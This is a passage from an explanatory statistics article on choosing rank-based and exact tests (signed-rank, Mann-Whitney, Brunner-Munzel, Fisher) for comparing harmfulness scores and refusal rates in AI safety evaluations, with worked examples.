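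Some larger studies also have this problem, though less obviously, because McNemar's test and the usual form of the signed-rank test ignore behaviours with the same outcome in both conditions. If a model refuses the same 35 of 40 requests before and after fine-tuning, at most five pairs remain, and the smallest possible p-value is again 0.0625.

A t-test, the standard test for averages, can give a p-value far below 0.05 with five pairs. That p-value depends on the assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution, which five observations are too few to check.

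Exact p-values also change in large steps. In the jailbreak example, the next most extreme result, three harmful responses against one, gives p = 34/70, or 0.49. With a threshold of 0.05, the test therefore has a false positive rate of at most 2.9% rather than 5%, which reduces its power. In Arawjo's simulations with 20 to 100 items, the exact form of McNemar's test gave false positives only about 1% of the time.

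### Why ranks suit harmfulness scores

Harmfulness scores cannot go below 0, and a model that usually refuses gets mostly zeros and a few much higher scores. Averages and standard deviations are sensitive to those few high scores. Suppose scores rise on all six behaviours in a test, by 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. A t-test gives p = 0.003. If the largest rise were 0.90 instead of 0.20, the evidence that harm increased would be at least as strong, but the t-test would give p = 0.14, because the large value increases the spread more than the average. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.031 in both cases, because it uses only the direction of each change and its rank by size.

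Rank-based tests also assume less about the scoring scale. A step from 0 to 0.25 on a judge's rubric may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 0.75 to 1. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, so unequal steps do not affect it. The signed-rank test benefits less because it compares the sizes of changes.

The signed-rank test has a smaller practical advantage over the t-test than textbook warnings suggest. For paired scores between 0 and 1, including simulated cases with 70% of scores at zero, Arawjo found average false positive rates of 4.8% for the signed-rank test and 4.9% for the t-test. Power was also similar, at 53.7% and 54.2%. Arawjo still recommends the signed-rank test, partly because it is slightly more conservative in small samples and does not assume normality. The evidence against normal-theory methods is much stronger for yes-or-no rates than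 for paired graded scores.

### "Nonparametric" does not mean free of assumptions

Rank-based tests are nonparametric, meaning they do not assume that the data follow a normal distribution or any other particular family of distributions. They still assume independent observations, so pseudoreplication distorts their results as badly as it distorts those of a t-test. They also require labels to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. For the signed-rank test, this means the differences must be symmetric around zero, as Hemerik and Goeman note for sign-flipping tests in general.

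Asymmetric changes are quite plausible in safety work. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the harmfulness score by 0.05 on 36 behaviours and raises it by 0.45 on the other four. The average change is zero, but the signed-rank test gives p ≈ 0.0001 in the direction of less harm. This is because the four large rises count only as the top four ranks out of 40, and the 36 small falls outweigh them. A sign-flipping test on the average change, without ranks, gives p = 1 for the same data. The signed-rank result is correct that most behaviours became slightly safer, but a team that reported it alone would miss the four that became much more dangerous.

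## How are graded scores compared when both conditions face the same behaviours?

In 1945 the chemist Frank Wilcoxon proposed two tests that replace measurements with their ranks, one for unpaired data and one for pairs. Noether (1992), in *Introduction to Wilcoxon (1945) Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, calls Wilcoxon's article "unpretentious", but both tests soon became central to nonparametric statistics. The test for pairs, the signed-rank test, works on what *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* describes as "a series of differences, some of which may be positive and some negative".

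### The calculation

Suppose a team scores ten behaviours from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and subtracts the first score from the second. Harmfulness rises on six behaviours, falls on two and stays the same on two. The team drops the two zeros, ranks the other differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. (The last column belongs to a variant explained below.)

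| Difference | Rank, zeros dropped | Rank, Pratt's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.5, then dropped |
| 0 | none | 1.5, then dropped |
| +0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.10 | 2 | 4 |
| +0.15 | 3 | 5 |
| +0.20 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.25 | 5 | 7 |
| +0.30 | 6 | 8 |
| +0.40 | 7 | 9 |
| +0.45 | 8 | 10 |

The ranks of the rises sum to 29 and those of the falls to 7. If fine-tuning had no effect, each of the eight differences was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sign patterns. The falls have a rank sum of 7 or less in 19 of them: one with no falls, seven with one, nine with two and two with three. The rises have a rank sum of 7 or less in another 19, so p = 38/256, or 0.148.

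A one-sided test counts only the first 19 patterns and gives p = 0.074. The team can use this test only if it decided before seeing the scores to test only for an increase.

### Direction alone: the sign test

The sign test counts how many differences are positive and ignores their sizes. Of the 256 sign patterns, 37 have two falls or fewer, so the two-sided p is 74/256, or 0.289.

This is almost twice the signed-rank p-value because the sign test treats all 28 patterns with exactly two falls as equally extreme, including the one in which the two largest changes are falls. The signed-rank test counts only nine of those 28 towards its p-value. The actual falls are the second and fifth smallest of the eight changes, and their modest size is extra evidence that harm increased.

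Taking the sizes of the differences into account can also weaken the evidence. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, analyses the heights of 15 pairs of corn plants, using data from Wilcoxon's article. The cross-fertilised plant was taller than the self-fertilised one in 13 pairs, but the two exceptions were the second and sixth largest differences. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.041, while the sign test would give 0.007.

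The sign test is useful when a paper publishes only counts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples in one area makes a model misbehave in others. It measured how far fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sport had shifted each of three models' preference towards a misaligned answer over an aligned one. In each model, the shift was positive for nine of ten validation pairs of answers. A sign test on nine out of ten gives p = 0.021. The signed-rank p-value could range from 0.004, if the exception was the smallest shift in size, to 0.084, if it was the largest.

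All three models share the same ten pairs, and the medical model wrote the answers, so the three results are not independent confirmations.

### Zeros and double refusals

Harmfulness scores produce many zero differences, because a model that refuses a request in both conditions usually scores 0 twice. In Yildirim's study, refusal rates on harmful tasks with no bio ran from 35.2% to 94.3%, depending on the model. At the highest rate, a model would refuse all but two or three of 40 tasks. Unless it refuses much less often in the other condition, the test will have very few nonzero differences to analyse.

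*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how clinical language models respond to patients' stated preferences, tested six mitigations on GPT-5.2. It used the signed-rank test to compare how aggressive the model's recommendations were with and without each mitigation. Each comparison had 13 pairs, but only two to five of the differences were non-zero, and the p-values ranged from 0.313 to 1.

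The tests had too few non-zero differences to reach significance. After correction for six tests, the threshold was 0.0083, which requires at least eight non-zero differences, all in the same direction. With two, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, the value for two of the mitigations. With five, it is 0.0625. The signed-rank test suited this kind of data, and the paper rightly attributes the lack of significant results to low power. The 13 pairs also came from a single clinical vignette, so they were hardly independent.

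Still, dropping the zeros discards the information that a mitigation left at least eight of 13 scores unchanged. A University of Minnesota course page on the signed-rank test accepts the practice but adds that it "still seems like cheating."

Dropping zeros can also give perverse results. Suppose that out of eight behaviours, six become more harmful, one becomes less harmful by a larger amount than any of the six increases, and one does not change. Dropping the zero gives p = 38/128, or 0.297. If the unchanged behaviour had instead become very slightly less harmful, the evidence for an increase in harm would be a little weaker, yet the p-value would fall to 64/256, or 0.25.

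John Pratt's method, published in 1959, avoids this. It ranks all the differences, including zeros, and only then discards the zeros' ranks. In the example, it yields p = 0.219, which is between the 0.25 for a tiny fall and the 0.195 for a tiny rise, as one would want.

In the team's data, the two zeros share ranks 1 and 2, so every other rank goes up by two. The falls now have a rank sum of 4 + 7 = 11. Only 18 patterns have a sum that low, so p = 36/256, or 0.141. This is slightly lower than 0.148 because adding two to every rank makes the number of falls matter more relative to their size. The two patterns with three small falls no longer count as extreme, since the smallest three ranks now sum to 12. The pattern in which the largest difference is the only fall now counts.

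*On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the two methods' efficiency in large samples and found that each is better in some situations. Pratt's method doesn't help a study with many double refusals either, because those pairs have a difference of zero, which has no sign to flip.

### Ties and software defaults

Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. If the largest rise in the team's data had been 0.40 instead of 0.45, the top two differences would each have rank 7.5. Tables of the signed-rank distribution assume ranks of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they don't give an exact p-value when there are ties. Here the table would still give 38/256, but a count using the actual ranks would give 36/256. The table counts an outcome where the only fall has rank 7, which is as extreme as the observed result, but with the tie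 that fall would have rank 7.5 and the outcome would be less extreme. The error is usually small. In one of the Minnesota page's examples, with 12 pairs, the table gives 0.039 and the correct count gives 0.033.

Ties are common in safety data because judges use coarse scales. StrongREJECT's scores move in steps of 0.125, so a non-zero difference can have only eight sizes. With yes-or-no labels, every non-zero difference has the same size, so the signed-rank test reduces to the sign test.

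Software packages handle ties and zeros differently, and the defaults have changed recently. The function for Wilcoxon's tests in the statistical language R can now compute exact p-values when there are ties (R Project, 2026). Exact p-values follow Pratt's method from version 4.6.0 onwards, according to the function's help page, the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. SciPy still drops zeros by default.

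| | SciPy | R, from version 4.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Dropped | Ranked by Pratt's method for exact p-values |
| No ties or zeros | Exact up to 50 pairs | Exact below 50 pairs |
| Ties or zeros | Exact up to 13 pairs, then normal approximation | Exact below 50 pairs |
| Two-sided p for the ten behaviours | 0.148 | 0.141 |

A safety comparison with 20 or 40 behaviours exceeds SciPy's limit of 13 pairs and will nearly always include some zeros, so SciPy uses the normal approximation by default. According to SciPy's documentation, this approximation may not be very accurate. The user can avoid it by requesting a permutation method, which samples sign patterns at random.

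Test results can change between software versions. *check results fuzzyRankTests*, an automatic comparison of old and new output from one R package, shows that the same data gave p = 0.034 with the old method and 0.037 with the new, while the test statistic went from 66.5 to 102. The commercial package SAS uses either an exact or a t distribution by default, depending on the number of observations, according to PSI AIMS's *R vs SAS vs StatXact*. A paper should therefore state the software version and the treatment of zeros, not just "Wilcoxon test".

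Rounding error can break ties. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so two differences of 0.05 may come out unequal in the seventeenth decimal place and get different ranks. In SciPy's four-pair illustration, this changes a one-sided p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. Rounding the differences before running the test prevents this, and R does something similar by default.

### What a significant result means

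The R and SciPy documentation defines the signed-rank test's null hypothesis as a distribution of differences that is symmetric about zero. Safety papers often describe it more loosely. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, justifies the test because it "only assumes that the differences are exchangeable under the null". However, the two scores within each pair are what must be exchangeable. Ten differences drawn independently from a skewed distribution are exchangeable with one another but can still violate the test's assumption.

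*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares models' alignment scores before and after fine-tuning. More than half of its comparisons gave p < 0.01, and it interprets this as a sign that the median difference is probably not zero. That interpretation is safe only when the differences are roughly symmetric. If fine-tuning makes a model slightly more harmful on 21 of 40 behaviours and much less harmful on the other 19, the median difference is a small rise in harmfulness. But the rises are the smallest changes, so they get the lowest 21 ranks, and the test gives p ≈ 0.02 in the direction of less harm.

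A significant result is good evidence that the condition had some effect. Deciding whether that effect amounts to "more harmful" requires examining the differences themselves, and with only a few dozen behaviours, researchers should plot every one.

### What counts as a pair

The signed-rank test also requires the two scores in each pair to be genuinely matched. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) attacked four models with harmful prompts from six categories. After Friedman's test (a rank test for more than two conditions) indicated differences between categories, they compared the categories two at a time with signed-rank tests. They report p < 0.001 for malicious use against representation and toxicity.

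That result seems hard to obtain from the data. There were seven prompts per category, and the prompts about malicious use don't pair naturally with those about toxicity. Even if the seven prompts could be paired, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/128, or 0.016. If the scores were paired by model instead, the four pairs would give a minimum of 2/16, or 0.125.

Treating every response as an observation doesn't help either. The published rates are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests 28 responses per model in each category. If so, the four models together gave 12 harmful responses to the malicious-use prompts and 3 to the toxicity prompts. However one pairs the responses, the lowest possible p-value is 2/512, or 0.004, which requires nine differences all in the same direction. Downey-Webb and colleagues acknowledge that having only seven prompts per category limits their statistical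 power, but the more serious problem is that the test did not fit the design.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models on ten agentic prompts, with at least 240 generations per prompt from each model. On one prompt, about a payroll deduction, two of the models gave harmful responses 4.1% and 70.7% of the time. The p-value for that difference was about 10⁻⁵⁷, but it applies only to generations from that prompt. For the overall comparison, the paper sensibly runs a paired t-test on the ten differences in rates instead of counting 2,460 generations as independent observations.

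A signed-rank test would have been equally valid. It does not assume that the ten differences follow a normal distribution, and its smallest possible p-value with ten pairs is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so it could have detected a consistent difference between models.

### How large is the difference?

The *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation* is the effect size that goes most directly with the signed-rank test. It is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total:

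(29 − 7) / 36 = 0.61

The correlation runs from −1, when every non-zero difference is a fall, to +1, when every one is a rise. In the team's data, rises account for 81% of the rank sum and falls for 19%. The correlation is the difference between those shares, which is 0.61 when calculated from the unrounded values.

This number is easy to compare across scales, but it does not measure the amount of harm. It would still be 0.61 if every difference were a tenth as large, or if the team added 90 behaviours that the model refused both times. Papers that report it should therefore also give the numbers of rises, falls and zeros.

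The *Hodges-Lehmann estimate* is in the units of the harmfulness score. To find it, the team averages every possible pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and takes the median. Ten differences give 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 averages, and their median here is 0.10. The ninth-smallest and ninth-largest of these averages are the ends of a 95.1% confidence interval. The interval here runs from −0.05 to 0.30, so fine-tuning might have made the model slightly safer or much more harmful.

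Zeros should stay in this calculation even if the test drops them, because, as the Minnesota page explains, ties and zeros are a problem only for the hypothesis test. If the team dropped its two zeros, it would get an estimate of 0.16 and an interval from −0.10 to 0.375, which would overstate the typical change. Older versions of R dropped zeros automatically. In the automatic comparison mentioned above, the old method gave an estimate of 2.5 and an interval starting at 0.5, while the new method gave an estimate of 2 and an interval starting at 0.

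The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is an estimate of the *pseudomedian*, which is the median of the average of two randomly chosen differences. Fay notes in *wsrTest function*, the help page for another exact version of the test, that the median, pseudomedian and mean are equal in a symmetric distribution. They can differ in a lopsided distribution, so the estimate should not then be called the average change in harm.

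An effect size also helps when a sample is large enough to make trivial differences statistically significant. Nawal and colleagues compared two conditions on 320 behaviours. Agents either fetched a web page and answered a harmful request in one step, or fetched the page first and received the request afterwards. For one model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was significant, but the average scores were 1.67 and 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5.

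*Alignment Forecasting* counts a fine-tuned model as misaligned only if it passes a one-sided signed-rank test at p < 0.05 and the average rise in its probability of misaligned answers exceeds a floor. The paper sets the floor by fine-tuning the same model on six harmless subjects, such as geography and music theory, and taking the average shift plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The floor is sensible because almost any fine-tuning moves the scores a little. But six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the shifts are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

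### When average harm is what matters

If a company expects a million harmful requests and its test behaviours represent them fairly, the total harm depends on the average score. A rank-based test is poorly suited to comparing total harm because it is designed to limit the influence of the largest changes. According to the Minnesota page, the signed-rank procedures can withstand arbitrary errors in up to about 29% of the differences, while a single error can shift an average by any amount. This robustness is useful when an extreme score is a judge's mistake, but much less useful when the score reflects real harm, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent.

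The alternative is to flip signs as before but add up the differences themselves instead of their ranks. Yildirim compared harm scores with a permutation test of this kind. In the team's data, the falls total 0.35, and 18 of the 256 patterns have falls totalling that or less, so p = 36/256, or 0.141. This matches the result from Pratt's method only by coincidence. The ordinary signed-rank count is 19 because it also includes the pattern in which the rise of 0.40 becomes the only fall. That difference has a rank of 7, which is low enough to count in the signed-rank test, but its size is above the 0.35 limit used here.

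The two approaches can give very different results when a few changes are large. In the earlier system-prompt example, 36 falls of 0.05 outweighed four rises of 0.45 in the signed-rank test. If the four rises were 0.90 instead, average harm would go up by 0.045, but the signed-rank result would still indicate less harm. The permutation test on the average would give p ≈ 0.41, which is reasonable because four behaviours can establish little about average harm in general. The drawback of this test is that its power can depend on a handful of observations.

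Testing the average makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of harm, and few judges' rubrics were designed to meet this condition. The permutation test also still relies on the symmetry assumption, as does any test that flips signs.

A team should choose between the two tests before it sees the scores, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false positive rate.

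## How are graded scores compared when the conditions face different behaviours?

The Mann-Whitney test compares two sets of graded scores when nothing links a score in one set to a particular score in the other, as when a team splits its behaviours between two conditions or compares two kinds of harm. Downey-Webb and colleagues used the signed-rank test to compare the average scores of seven prompts about malicious use with those of seven about toxicity. These prompts had no natural pairs, so the Mann-Whitney test would have been more suitable. It often suits comparisons of training methods too, with each trained model as one observation.

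When two conditions are tested on different behaviours, a difference in their scores can come from the behaviours as well as from the conditions. If one half of a test set contains the requests that models usually refuse, the condition tested on that half will look safer. A team that splits its test set should therefore split it at random.

### One test, several names

The "Wilcoxon rank-sum test", "Mann-Whitney U test" and "Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test" are the same test. Wilcoxon's 1945 test for unpaired data worked only for groups of equal size, and its table covered 5 to 10 observations in each. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, developed an equivalent test using a different count, which they called U. Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, found that at least six researchers or teams,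 including the psychologist Leon Festinger, developed the test independently between 1945 and 1952.

"Wilcoxon test" is ambiguous because it could mean the test for paired data or the one for unpaired data, so a paper should give the full name. R runs either test from the same function, depending on whether the user marks the data as paired.

### The calculation

Suppose a team tests five behaviours under condition A and five different ones under condition B. The scores under A are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50. The scores under B are 0.15, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The team compares every B score with every A score, which makes 25 pairs.

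| Score under B | A scores below it |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5 |
| Total (U) | 21 |

U is the number of pairs in which B scores higher, with each tie counting as half. Wilcoxon's version gets the same answer from ranks. When all ten scores are ranked together, B's scores take ranks 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which sum to 36. Subtracting 15, the lowest possible sum of five ranks, gives U = 21.

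If the condition made no difference, each of the 252 ways to choose A's five ranks from the ten would be equally likely. A's ranks are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, which sum to 19. Berry and colleagues list the arrangements for five observations against five, and 12 of them have a sum of 19 or less. Another 12 are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 24/252, or 0.095. To reach p < 0.05 with groups this small, B would have to score higher in at least 23 of the 25 pairs.

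### The probability of superiority

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives 21/25 = 0.84. This is the *probability of superiority*, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen behaviour under B scores higher than a randomly chosen one under A, with ties again counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither condition tends to score higher.

Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity the AUC, the area under the curve that describes how well a score separates two classes. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, compares it to the share of points a group wins in a contest where every observation in one group plays every observation in the other. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs that B wins minus the share that A wins, here 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

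Like the rank-biserial correlation for pairs, the probability of superiority does not measure the amount of harm. To estimate the difference in score units, the team can take the median of the 25 differences between B's and A's scores (the unpaired Hodges-Lehmann estimate). The median is 0.35, and the third-smallest and third-largest differences give a 96.8% interval from −0.10 to 0.70. The estimate describes the effect well only if B's scores look like A's moved up by a fixed amount.

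### What the test does and does not test

Many textbooks and papers describe the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians. Hart (2001) warned doctors against this reading in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, but the review *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* still describes the test this way.

Suppose a model refuses 19 of 20 behaviours under A and 12 of 20 different behaviours under B, where refusals score 0 and every other response scores 0.5. The median is zero in both conditions, yet the exact test gives p = 0.020. Medians can also be very different when the probability of superiority is close to 0.5.

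Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, explain why descriptions of the test vary so much. The same p-value can go with several sets of hypotheses and assumptions, which they call perspectives, and each one supports a different interpretation. Karch sets out three for ordered data, all of which also require independent observations:

| Null hypothesis | Further assumption |
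|---|---|
| The two distributions are identical | None |
| The medians are equal | If the medians are equal, the distributions are identical |
| The probability of superiority is 0.5 | If it is 0.5, the distributions are identical |

The first perspective requires only weak assumptions about the data, but rejecting its null hypothesis shows only that the distributions differ in some way. The other two allow a claim about direction but require a strong assumption. When Karch simulated two populations with equal medians and different shapes, the rate of falsely finding a difference in medians rose towards 100% as the samples grew.

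The assumption would hold if the condition only shifted every score by the same amount. The medians, the means and every percentile would then differ by that amount. Harmfulness scores cannot all shift equally, because they are bounded at 0 and 1. For example, if fine-tuning raised every score by 0.1, there would be no refusals left, since refusals score 0.

Researchers nonetheless use the test to claim that one thing is better than another. Schlag (2015), in *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing?*, surveyed 32 economics papers that used this test or the signed-rank test and found that all of them drew such a conclusion without the assumptions it needs.

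Mann and Whitney had a narrower kind of difference in mind, in which one condition has the larger share of scores above every possible cut-off. Then that condition has the higher mean, its median is at least as high, and the probability of superiority favours it. A team can check for this by plotting the share of scores above each cut-off for both conditions. In the example with five behaviours each, B's lowest score is above A's lowest, its second-lowest above A's second-lowest, and so on, so the two curves never cross. With samples this small, the curves may still cross in the wider population. If they cross clearly in the data, the team would need to define "more harmful" before testing for it.

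### When ranks and averages disagree

Suppose A scores 0.2 on all ten of its behaviours, while B scores 0.1 on eight and 1.0 on two. A scores higher in 80 of the 100 pairs, so A's probability of superiority is 0.80, and the exact Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.011. But B has the higher average score, 0.28 compared with 0.20 for A.

A permutation test on the averages gives p = 0.47. Nearly all of the difference comes from two responses, and random relabelling would put both in the same condition almost half the time. The averages therefore provide weak evidence that B is worse, while the ranks provide fairly strong evidence that the conditions differ, with A usually scoring higher.

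Karch discusses a medical case with the same structure. A therapy does nothing for 90% of patients and improves the other 10% by 20 points, while every patient in the control group improves by 1 point. The therapy has the higher average improvement, but a random control patient has a 90% chance of improving more than a random therapy patient. Karch suggests that this probability matters more than the average to an individual patient, who will get only one outcome.

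This reasoning applies poorly to harmful requests, because most of the people at risk are not the users who choose the model. If the ten behaviours were representative, a fifth of requests would get a fully harmful answer under B and none under A. As in a paired comparison, a claim about total harm needs the average score or the share of responses above some level of severity. The probability of superiority supports a weaker claim about which condition usually gives the more harmful answer.

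The average still depends on the numbers assigned to the scale. B has the higher average only if a fully harmful answer counts for more than 0.6, three times the harm of an answer scored 0.2. That seems safe to assume for a working nerve agent recipe, but it may not be for a rude message. In another of Karch's examples, two groups of 10,000 patients had the same average on a scale coded 1, 2, 3 and 4. Recoding the lowest level from 1 to 0 made the treatment look effective (p = 0.005), while the Mann-Whitney result stayed the same.

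Rank comparisons can also be circular. Suppose model A scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, model B scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and model C scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A scores higher than B in five of the nine pairs, B scores higher than C in five, and C scores higher than A in five. All three average 0.5. Pairwise probabilities of superiority may therefore not give a consistent ranking.

### Refusals and other ties

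The Mann-Whitney test keeps zeros, unlike the usual signed-rank test. All refusals share an average rank, and each pair of refusals, one from each condition, adds half a point to U. As with the signed-rank test, an exact p-value is still valid with ties if the software counts arrangements of the actual ranks.

Statistics software has not always handled tied values well. *Assumptions and testing* (2015), a statistician's blog post, revisits a comparison in which 11 packages did not all give the same result for the same data. The data came from rats balancing on a rotating cylinder, and 19 of the 24 values were identical. The post adds that a rank-based test isn't very attractive when so many values are tied.

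Ties also hide differences in severity. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 40 behaviours in each condition, and each of the eight harmful responses under B is worse than all eight under A. Most pairs consist of two refusals, so the probability of superiority is only 0.52, with p ≈ 0.66. A test on the harmful responses alone would give p = 0.0002.

Omitting tied observations is usually a mistake when comparing harmfulness scores, because most ties are refusals, the outcome that safety training aims for. *Case for omitting tied observations in the two-sample t-test* argues for leaving ties out, but dropping refusals also changes which behaviours the test compares. If fine-tuning makes a model answer many mildly harmful requests that it used to refuse, the average severity of its non-refusals may fall even though the model has become more dangerous. It is better to report the refusal rate and the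 severity of the remaining responses separately, alongside a test on all the scores.

### Unequal spread and the Brunner-Munzel test

Harmfulness scores often differ between conditions in spread as well as in level. A well-trained model may score close to zero on everything, while a fine-tuned version refuses some requests and fully answers others. The Mann-Whitney test calculates its p-value as if both conditions had the same distribution, so a difference in spread can distort the result.

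The distortion depends on which condition has more behaviours. Take two normal distributions with the same centre, one of them twice as spread out as the other. In large samples, these are the false positive rates for the hypothesis that the probability of superiority is 0.5:

| Behaviours in the more spread-out condition | False positive rate at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Half as many as in the other | 8.7% |
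| The same number | 5.9% |
| Twice as many | 3.3% |

Using equal numbers of behaviours thus removes much of the problem, but using larger samples does not. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) reports an extreme simulation with 1,000 observations per group and one group 30 times as spread out as the other. The estimated probability of superiority averaged 0.50001, which supports the paper's argument that the test concerns this probability and not equality of distributions. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas the ordinary test assumes 0.0129, so it would give false positives about 10% of the time.

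Brunner and Munzel (2000), in *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem*, proposed a test that estimates the variability from the data in each condition separately. For each of the five B scores in the earlier example, the team finds the share of A scores below it, which gives 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. For each A score, the shares of B scores below it are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The variances of the two lists are 0.068 and 0.028. Dividing each by its number of behaviours and adding them gives the squared standard error:

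0.068/5 + 0.028/5 = 0.0192, so the standard error is 0.139

The test statistic is the distance of the probability of superiority from 0.5, in standard errors:

(0.84 − 0.5) / 0.139 = 2.45

Comparing the Brunner-Munzel statistic with a t distribution (here with about 6.8 degrees of freedom) gives p ≈ 0.045, against 0.095 from the Mann-Whitney test. It would be wrong to prefer the smaller p-value, because Brunner and Munzel warn that no simple approximation can be expected to be accurate with fewer than ten observations per group. A later version of the test replaces the t distribution with a count of all 252 ways to divide the scores between the two groups, and gives p = 20/252, or 0.079.

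The same approximation gives a 95% interval for the probability of superiority from 0.51 to 1.17, although a probability cannot exceed 1. In *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, Fay and Malinovsky (2018) developed intervals that agree with the Mann-Whitney test's p-values, so that an interval excluding 0.5 is not reported alongside a non-significant result.

In Brunner and Munzel's simulations with ten or more observations per group, the approximation's false positive rate stayed close to the 5% threshold, between 4.6% and 5.7%, while the Mann-Whitney test's ranged from 2.8% to 12.2%. They also applied the approximation to pain after surgery in 14 treated patients and 11 controls, scored from 1 to 5 like many judges' ratings. The probability that a control patient had more pain than a treated patient was 0.79, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.64.

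Karch recommends the Brunner-Munzel test as the default and found that it had about as much power as the Mann-Whitney test, except with skewed data and unequal group sizes. This exception matters because harmfulness scores are usually skewed. However, *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* found that the Brunner-Munzel test gives too many false positives in small samples. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* found that both the approximate and the permutation versions performed poorly on a three-point scale with ten observations per group. In those cases it favours Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread.

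With a few dozen behaviours per condition, the Brunner-Munzel test is the better choice for testing which condition tends to score higher. With fewer than ten, the exact Mann-Whitney test is safer, but it supports only the claim that the distributions differ.

The choice of test matters in the example where A always scored 0.2. The Mann-Whitney test gave p = 0.011, but the Brunner-Munzel test gives p = 0.051. If A really never varies, its ten scores are no more informative than one, and the only evidence about direction is that eight of B's ten scores were below 0.2. Ten flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time.

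### The cost of ignoring pairs

Stata's *ranksum* manual page describes the Mann-Whitney test as one for unmatched data. Software will still run it on paired scores, and the result can be badly misleading. Suppose a model scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95 on ten behaviours, and fine-tuning raises every score by 0.04. All ten changes are increases, so the signed-rank test gives p = 0.002. The Mann-Whitney test gives p ≈ 0.74 because it also compares scores across different behaviours, and a rise of 0.04 is small relative to the differences between them.

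The loss depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. If their rank correlation is 0.5, the Mann-Whitney test's actual false positive rate in large samples is about 0.6% instead of 5%. A difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time is detected by the Mann-Whitney test only about 51% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, this falls to about 6%.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues at IBM Research applied the test to paired data in this way in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025). They gave 520 harmful prompts to open models under different wordings, and a judge model rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table gives one set of comparisons, in which the only change was whether a system prompt told the model to be cautious and harmless. The success rate is the share of responses rated 3 or higher.

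| Model | Success rate with the system prompt | Success rate without it | Mann-Whitney p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.0001 |
| Zephyr DPO | 11.7% | 10.4% | 0.95 |
| Zephyr SFT | 96.2% | 92.9% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 8.3% | 16.5% | 0.00007 |
| Mistral-CAI | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.39 |

Machado and colleagues chose an unpaired rank test because the ratings were ordered categories and did not follow a normal distribution. Those reasons justify using ranks, but not an unpaired test. Both wordings used the same 520 prompts, so the signed-rank test would have been more suitable.

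Using an unpaired test probably did not create the four significant results. Prompts that draw a harmful answer under one wording tend to do so under the other, and this positive correlation makes the unpaired test too conservative. The two non-significant results are less informative, because a paired test might have found a difference. The p-values depend on all five ratings, while the success rates depend only on whether a rating reaches 3, so Zephyr DPO can have both a larger change in success rate and a much larger p-value than Mistral-CAI.

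## How are refusals and harmful responses compared as yes-or-no outcomes?

Many judges only label each response as harmful or not, and many papers publish only the counts. Fisher's exact test compares two such counts when the conditions are tested on different behaviours, and McNemar's test compares them when the behaviours are the same. Each test has several versions, and with a few dozen behaviours, these can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 for the same data.

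### Fisher's exact test

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 9 of 20 behaviours under condition A and to 3 of 20 different behaviours under condition B.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Condition B | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Fisher's test takes all the totals as given. If the condition made no difference, the 12 harmful responses would fall at random among the 40 behaviours. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The probability that exactly a of the 12 fall under condition A is then

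C(20, a) × C(20, 12 − a) / C(40, 12)

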